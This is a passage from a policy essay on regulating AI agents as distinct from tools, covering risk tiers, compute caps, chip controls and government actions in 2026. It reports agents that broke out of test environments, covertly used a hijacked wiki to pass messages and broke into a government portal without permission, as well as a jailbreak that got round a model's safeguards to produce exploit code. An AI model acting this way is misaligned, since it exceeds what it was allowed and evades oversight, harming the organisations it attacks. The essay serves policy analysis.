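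The strict reading also makes a model's tier unstable. Aguirre lists GPT-4 as a system without strong autonomy. Hobbyists easily put GPT-4 into scaffolds in 2023, but the resulting agents often got stuck. The classification therefore depends on both how hard a model is to convert into an agent and how well that agent works. If somebody published a better scaffold a year after a model's release, the model could move from RT-2 to RT-3 even though its parameters hadn't changed. Its developer would then have needed approval before training the model, which it had already finished doing.

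Under a looser reading, the chat model would stay in RT-2 because only the form its developer sells would count. This would make the rule easy to avoid. One company could sell the model, another could sell a scaffold, and the customer could connect them. The scaffold has no intelligence, so it would be in RT-0. The RT-3 system would exist only on the customer's computer, and nobody would have registered it. The model's developer could also argue that the model is passive however people use it, because a scaffold leaves every parameter the same and so doesn't modify the model. Or a company could have an employee approve each of the agent's actions and call this significant oversight, though in Anthropic's data, users approved almost all requests for approval.

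The two rules also treat the burden of proof differently. For a safe harbour, the developer has to show that its model is passive. The tiers don't specify who must show that a model is easy to convert. If the regulator had to, the same chat model could stay in RT-2 because the regulator couldn't prove it was easy to convert, and still face strict liability because the developer couldn't prove it was passive.

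Regulators could replace the vague words with numbers. For example, they might call a model easy to convert if $3,000 of training and a public scaffold let it solve half the problems in SWE-bench Verified. The model that Shen and colleagues trained reached 46.6% at about that price, so it would narrowly count as passive. The much smaller model that Zhang and colleagues used would not count as passive, because it solved 57.2% of a slightly different selection of problems before they trained it. A numerical test would be clear to developers and would allow designs that are hard to convert, perhaps including Bengio's Predictor. But by 2026 an ordinary small model could fail it, so regulators would have to either raise the threshold regularly, allowing more capable agents each time, or accept that the rule covers most general models. A coding test would also miss a model that was poor at programming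 but good at running a long fraud.

Lawmakers could instead put the main duties on whoever connects a model to tools and lets it run on its own, much as China's guidelines regulate agents in use. A chat model would stay lightly regulated, but a hospital that turned one into an autonomous clinic would need a safety case. This approach distinguishes tools from agents much better than a test of what a model could become. However, regulators would have to find everyone who runs such a system, including small teams using open models on rented computers.

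## Enforcing limits and redirecting research

Proposals for enforcing limits on AI usually start with compute, because training a leading general model occupies tens of thousands of specialised chips for months. By contrast, small teams on rented computers are hard to find because they need little hardware.

### Caps on compute

Aguirre proposes hard limits of 10²⁷ FLOP on the total computation used to produce any model's output, including training, and 10²⁰ FLOP per second on the speed at which any model runs. Governments could adjust both limits later, and developers would have to report any model that exceeded 1% of either. Aguirre roughly estimates that reaching the speed limit would take about 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips. A cluster running at that speed would perform 10²⁷ FLOP in about four months.

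When Aguirre wrote this in March 2025, nobody had trained a model that large. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the largest training runs have now probably passed 10²⁶ FLOP, and compute for the biggest models has grown about fivefold a year. At that pace a tenfold increase takes about 17 months, so the cap would soon affect the leading developers if it didn't already.

Aguirre would enforce the limits partly through the chips. A single firm, ASML, makes the machines that etch advanced chips. TSMC manufactures most of the chips, and a few companies such as Nvidia design them. A government would therefore need cooperation from only a handful of companies. Each chip would hold a secret key for signing messages, which would make several controls possible.

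A chip could prove roughly where it is. If a station sends it a message and gets a signed reply 2 milliseconds later, the signal has travelled at most 600 km there and back, so the chip is within 300 km of the station. A chip could also connect only to chips on an approved list, which would limit the size of clusters. It could stop after a licensed amount of computation until a regulator renewed the licence, or keep a model below a set speed. Chips could also produce cryptographic proof of the code, data and compute used to train a model.

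A cap's main weakness is that it limits capability without distinguishing tools from agents. When Shen and colleagues turned a 32-billion-parameter model into a coding agent, they added only about 0.02% to its training compute, and the total stayed below even the reporting threshold. Yet the cap would forbid a goal-free predictor that took 2 × 10²⁷ FLOP to train.

The speed limit has the same problem. Running a model takes roughly 2 FLOP per parameter for each token, so under the cap a model with a trillion parameters could produce up to 50 million tokens a second. That is enough to run a million agents at 50 tokens a second each.

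Aguirre accepts that a compute cap is a "somewhat blunt tool", because compute is a proxy for capability and capability is a proxy for risk. Aguirre intends the caps mainly to prevent runaway superintelligence, and relies on liability and risk tiers to deal with agents. The caps may well help prevent runaway superintelligence, but they would turn the policy of slowing humanlike AI into a limit on all large models.

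Attested training is the exception, because a regulator who could verify the training code could look for long runs of reinforcement learning on many-step tasks. A rule could then treat a predictor and an agent of the same size differently. However, somebody would have to decide which tasks count, and the proof would cover only what happened on the attested chips, not a scaffold written afterwards or a low-compute conversion of a predictor into an agent on older hardware.

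### How quickly a cap wears out

Developers keep finding ways to get the same performance from less computation. If efficiency improves by a factor g each year, the compute needed after t years to match a model that now takes 10²⁷ FLOP is

10²⁷ / gᵗ.

Aguirre cites a figure of 2.5 from research on image recognition, which gives 6.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP after three years. Newer estimates for language models vary widely. The costs in the table use the same GPU price and speed as the earlier estimate for a 32-billion-parameter model. At that price and speed, 10²⁷ FLOP would cost about $1.4 billion today.

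| Yearly gain in efficiency | Compute needed after three years | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5 times | 6.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP | $89 million |
| 2 to 6 times | 1.3 × 10²⁶ to 4.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP | $170 million to $6 million |
| 9 times | 1.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP | $1.9 million |
| 40 times | 1.6 × 10²² FLOP | $22,000 |

The range of 2 to 6 comes from the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which relies on a 2024 study. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) estimates a gain of about 9 times a year among the most efficient models, with a range of 3 to 40. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) reaches a similar figure by combining a gain of about 3 times a year in pretraining with Anthropic's informal estimate of a further 3 times from post-training.

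Nine is probably the best single figure for the frontier, but it may overstate how fast a cap would lose its effect. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) finds that efficiency gains depend strongly on scale. At 10¹⁶ FLOP, a tiny amount of computation, efficiency may have risen only about 20-fold over ten years, compared with an earlier estimate of 22,000-fold for language models in general. A cap would stop developers from increasing scale, so they might benefit less from new methods than they have so far. In the same study, a single change of network design accounts for 72% of the measured gains, on a logarithmic scale. A regulator therefore couldn't count on the cap weakening smoothly and might have to react to a sudden jump in efficiency.

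Cheaper hardware adds to the problem. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) estimates that computation per dollar grows by a factor of about 1.3 each year, which would further cut the costs in the table by more than half over three years. It concludes that monitoring must either cover a great deal of computation from the start or keep expanding to cover ever smaller amounts.

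If the compute needed for a given capability falls 9-fold a year, regulators who wanted to hold capability constant would have to lower the cap to 1.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP within three years. That is less than a quarter of the compute probably used to train the 32-billion-parameter model, and many organisations could afford it. A cap might therefore give people a few years, which is useful if they use the time to improve oversight, but it isn't a permanent limit, as Aguirre acknowledges.

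### Other places to intervene

AI systems depend on more than chips. *You Can't Export Control the Future*, from the International Center for Law & Economics, argues that the debate pays too much attention to denying rivals hardware and too little to the points where AI interacts with the world, such as cloud services, identity systems and security controls. A regulator can observe different things at each of these points.

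| Point of control | What it can reveal or block | What escapes |
|---|---|---|
| Closed model weights | Who uses the model, which tools it requests, how long it works | Stolen copies, models trained to imitate it, the developer's own internal agents |
| Published weights | The release itself, and hosting by large companies | Every private copy and whatever people do with it |
| Cloud providers | The customer's identity, the size and length of a rental | Small jobs, privately owned chips, providers abroad |
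| Payments and accounts | Purchases, contracts, new accounts, access to records | Agents that use a person's account or break in |
| Disclosure of training methods | Training on long tasks, lasting memory, the source of practice tasks | False reports, and scaffolds that other people add |

Limits on access to payments and accounts fit the policy best, because agents need that access much more than tools do. A model that drafts treatment plans never needs a bank account, whereas an autonomous clinic has to order drugs, book rooms and change medical records. Suppliers could refuse orders from software unless a named person had authorised them, up to a set amount. This would restrict the autonomous clinic without affecting the drafting tool, and nobody would have to measure the model's agency.

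Access rules wouldn't stop an agent that breaks them, though. According to LawAI's *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, OpenAI has admitted that its agents hijacked a German wiki to use as a secret message board and broke into a non-public Australian government portal. Nobody had given them accounts there. Access rules are therefore better at slowing the commercial use of agents than at containing an agent that is already attacking computers.

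A cloud provider can see that a customer has rented 32 GPUs for two days, but not whether the customer is training an agent or modelling a protein. To find out, the provider would have to inspect the customer's code, and many businesses would object. Providers could more easily check for software that runs continuously for months and constantly contacts outside services, though ordinary web servers do this too.

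Open weights weaken nearly all of these controls. Developers lose control of a model once they publish its weights, so export controls work only at certain points, as Khawam explains in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (2026). *The Open-Weight Paradox* notes that a January 2025 US rule on exporting advanced model weights did not cover published ones. A company could therefore avoid the rule by publishing its model's weights.

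By 2026 some US officials wanted to restrict Chinese open models. Lawfare reports that the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said sanctions were "on the table", while Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and more than 230 other organisations warned against broad restrictions. Sanctions could keep large American companies from hosting the models, but wouldn't remove copies that people had already downloaded. They would also affect a hospital's question-answering system as much as an agent built from the same model.

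Aguirre would give open models no exemption from safety rules and have regulators assume that users will remove any safeguard they can. By the same reasoning, regulators should expect somebody to turn a capable general model into an agent within days of its publication. The only reliable time to act is before publication, when regulators don't yet know whether most people would use the model as a tool.

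### What governments did in 2026

The United States showed in June how quickly a state can withdraw a closed model. On 2 June President Trump signed the executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, which created a voluntary framework for "covered frontier models". Developers could give the government access to them for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners. The order expressly did not authorise mandatory licensing.

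Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 a week later. On 12 June, citing national security, the government told the company to suspend access for all foreign nationals, including the company's own foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that Amazon researchers had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to produce code that exploited the flaw. Anthropic trained a new filter that blocks the technique more than 99% of the time but also blocks more harmless requests than before. The government lifted the controls on 30 June.

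The two sides disagreed about whether the action was justified. *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (Lawrence, 2026) reports a senior official's view that the company had responded recklessly to the concerns. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) supports giving government the power to block unsafe models through a transparent legal process, but says this action didn't meet that standard. In later tests by Anthropic, several weaker models, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same vulnerabilities. *Why Washington's AI Export Control Couldn't Hold* (Cody, 2026) argues that this made the restriction hard to sustain.

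Two weeks after the order to Anthropic, OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 to selected partners at the government's request, and the government approved a wider launch in July. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* calls the framework voluntary "in name only", and the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) also describes it as a licensing system in practice.

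Under the executive order, the director of the National Security Agency decides which models are covered, using a classified test of their cyber capabilities, not their agency. The disputed request to Fable 5 didn't depend on agency either. It was essentially to read some code and fix its flaws, which a chat model can do. A government could use the same powers against highly autonomous systems, but it would have to announce that criterion, because developers who don't know the rule can't respond to it by building tools instead of agents. According to *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Conner, 2026), the framework was still unpublished in October and its coverage was unclear.

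The European inquiries bear more directly on agency, because they concern agents that left their test environments and hacked other organisations. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) describes a Euronews report that the EU's AI Office requested information from OpenAI and Anthropic in October, after judging the documents they had volunteered insufficient. EU tech chief Henna Virkkunen did not name the companies, but said the requests covered security, outside evaluation and monitoring of how models are used. One question was whether developers test models in environments that the models cannot break out of.

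Formal proceedings could open in December or January, according to a Bloomberg report summarised in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). Fines could reach 3% of a company's yearly sales. The Commission has confirmed only that it sent the requests and is assessing the replies.

The AI Act exempts research, and lawyers who doubt that the Commission can act point out that both incidents happened during tests. People familiar with the Commission's thinking believe that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risk during internal research. The Commission's own guidelines give it some support. According to LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky*, the guidelines treat serious cybersecurity breaches related to a model as reportable incidents, but they aren't binding.

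Developers test their most capable agents internally before they sell them, and may never sell some of them. If the exemption covers an agent that escapes from a test and breaks into a real company, EU law would apply mainly to the safer systems that reach customers. It seems more sensible to exempt an experiment only while its effects stay inside the laboratory, though the courts may not read the Act that way.

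In September, President Xi urged keeping AI under human control at a White House summit where Trump resisted curbs (The Business Times, *'Under human control'*, 2026). The two governments still agreed to set up an AI safety channel (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*). In November, Trump opposed global regulation at a meeting in Shenzhen where Xi again asked for coordination on safety (EconoTimes, *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination*, 2026).

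Bessent then announced that the two leaders had agreed to keep humans involved in all military decisions that use AI. According to *Trump and Xi Agree Humans Must Stay in Control of Military AI* (Faisal, 2026), the wording was that AI should not be "autonomous for major military actions". This is the clearest statement about agency that either government made in these talks, but *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) notes that neither side has explained how it would work. An officer who approves an AI's plan in five seconds is involved in the decision, but may be no more careful than the testers who approved dangerous commands in Anthropic's experiment. The agreement also doesn't cover civilian agents, which China is promoting.

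### Paying for tools

Governments can support tool AI without a treaty. In Keep The Future Human, Aguirre proposes an "Apollo project" for controllable AI as an alternative to a race for AGI. It would fund security features on chips, methods for proving that software has properties such as a working off-switch, work to convert existing programs into provably secure ones, and scientific research that uses AI. Aguirre also suggests public or non-profit AI developers, modeled on Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser.

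Some such money is already available. Canada and Germany have promised funding to LawZero, and the June executive order told US officials to look for grants that could support AI systems that detect vulnerabilities. These systems strengthen defence, but the ability to find vulnerabilities also helps an attacker's agent.

Grants, prizes and public purchasing would affect the choice between tools and agents differently. Suppose a health agency wants software that predicts dangerous drug interactions, and each attempt costs $10 million and has a one in four chance of success. With $40 million in grants, the agency could fund four teams and expect one success. It could choose narrow designs and require the teams to keep them narrow. But it would also pay for the failures, and its officials may choose the wrong teams.

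If only one team tries, a prize would have to exceed $40 million to be worth the attempt, and a team that expects rivals would want more. The agency pays nothing if everyone fails, but each team has to risk $10 million of its own. Large AI companies, which also build agents, can afford that more easily than a university can. A prize also rewards the result regardless of method, so if an autonomous agent designed the winning software, the prize would help finance agents unless its rules forbade them. Prizes work best when judges can easily test an entry, as with proofs and proteins.

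Public purchasing gives a government more influence over how people use AI. If 1,000 public hospitals each paid $50,000 a year for AI software, its makers would have a market worth $50 million a year. The contracts could require that doctors approve treatment plans and that the system's memory be erased after each case, and they could prohibit the system from sending orders directly to the pharmacy. Companies might then develop good tools without any ban on agents. But governments also want to save money, and a ministry short of doctors may decide to buy an autonomous clinic instead.

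Publication norms are the least burdensome measure. Journals and funders could ask researchers to withhold inexpensive methods for turning models into agents, but still publish work on narrow models and oversight. This might slow small teams, which depend heavily on published methods and collections of practice tasks. It would do little to slow leading companies, which can develop their own methods, and it would make agents harder for independent researchers to study. Researchers could instead give sensitive details to a regulator in confidence. In the United States, a legal ban on publishing algorithms would probably raise free-speech problems, so these norms would have to be mostly voluntary.

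Purchasing rules for public services and grants for narrow scientific models look like the best options. Neither takes agents off the market, but both could still do some good, because tools that are hard to convert into agents do little to speed up the development of agents.

### Earlier cases of restraint

Biologists have held back from some things they could do or were close to doing. Human reproductive cloning is the longest-lasting example. Scientists cloned Dolly the sheep in 1996, and nobody has credibly reported a cloned baby since. Many countries ban the practice, though the United States has no federal ban. The UN General Assembly adopted a non-binding declaration against human cloning in 2005.

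Restraint on human cloning held largely because few people wanted a clone. Dolly was the only lamb born from 277 attempts, a failure rate that would be unacceptable in human pregnancies, and infertile couples had other ways to have children. A laboratory also couldn't easily hide a cloned person. But norms in the neighbouring field of gene editing didn't stop He Jiankui from announcing gene-edited babies in 2018. A Chinese court later sentenced him to three years in prison.

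The pause on recombinant DNA is more like this proposal, since scientists stopped some experiments while they worked out how to do them safely. In 1974 a group led by the biochemist Paul Berg asked researchers to postpone certain experiments that combined DNA from different organisms. The following year, about 140 people met at Asilomar in California and agreed that riskier experiments needed stricter containment. They wanted some experiments, for example, to use weakened bacteria that could not survive outside a laboratory. The US National Institutes of Health issued rules in 1976, then relaxed them as the feared harms did not appear.

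That pause was short, and relatively few laboratories could do the work. Many of them depended on public grants, so researchers who broke the rules could lose their funding. The biotechnology industry hardly existed yet.

Research on mirror life involves a distinction between useful components and self-reproducing organisms, much like the one between tools and agents. Mirror bacteria would consist of mirror-image versions of the molecules in ordinary living things, and immune systems might not recognise them. In December 2024, 38 scientists, including some who had hoped to create mirror cells, warned in *Science* that nobody should make mirror bacteria. They did not want to stop work on mirror-image molecules, which may make useful medicines. But nobody is close to making mirror bacteria and no company earns money from them, so there has been little temptation yet to ignore the warning.

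Agents lack most of these advantages. Tens of millions of people already use them, and companies profit from them. Getting from a mirror-image molecule to a living mirror cell would take years of research, but a team can turn a chat model into a coding agent in days, and the converted model looks the same as any other file.

Conditions for enforcing limits are better for the most expensive agent training. It requires large clusters, only a few companies can do it, and several of their leaders have called for slower development. The situation resembles that of recombinant DNA in 1974, but these companies don't depend on public grants, so a government would need another way to make them comply. It could use control of chips or the power to stop a release, which the United States demonstrated in June.

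As another precedent, Aguirre notes that no military has built an army of cloned or genetically engineered soldiers, although this is probably possible. Aguirre stresses that militaries chose not to, and that attempts to stop a major power from developing a technology it strongly wants have a poor record. Chip controls and inspections could therefore help the United States and China trust each other to keep a limit that both already wanted, but they are much less likely to hold back a government that thinks it would win the race.
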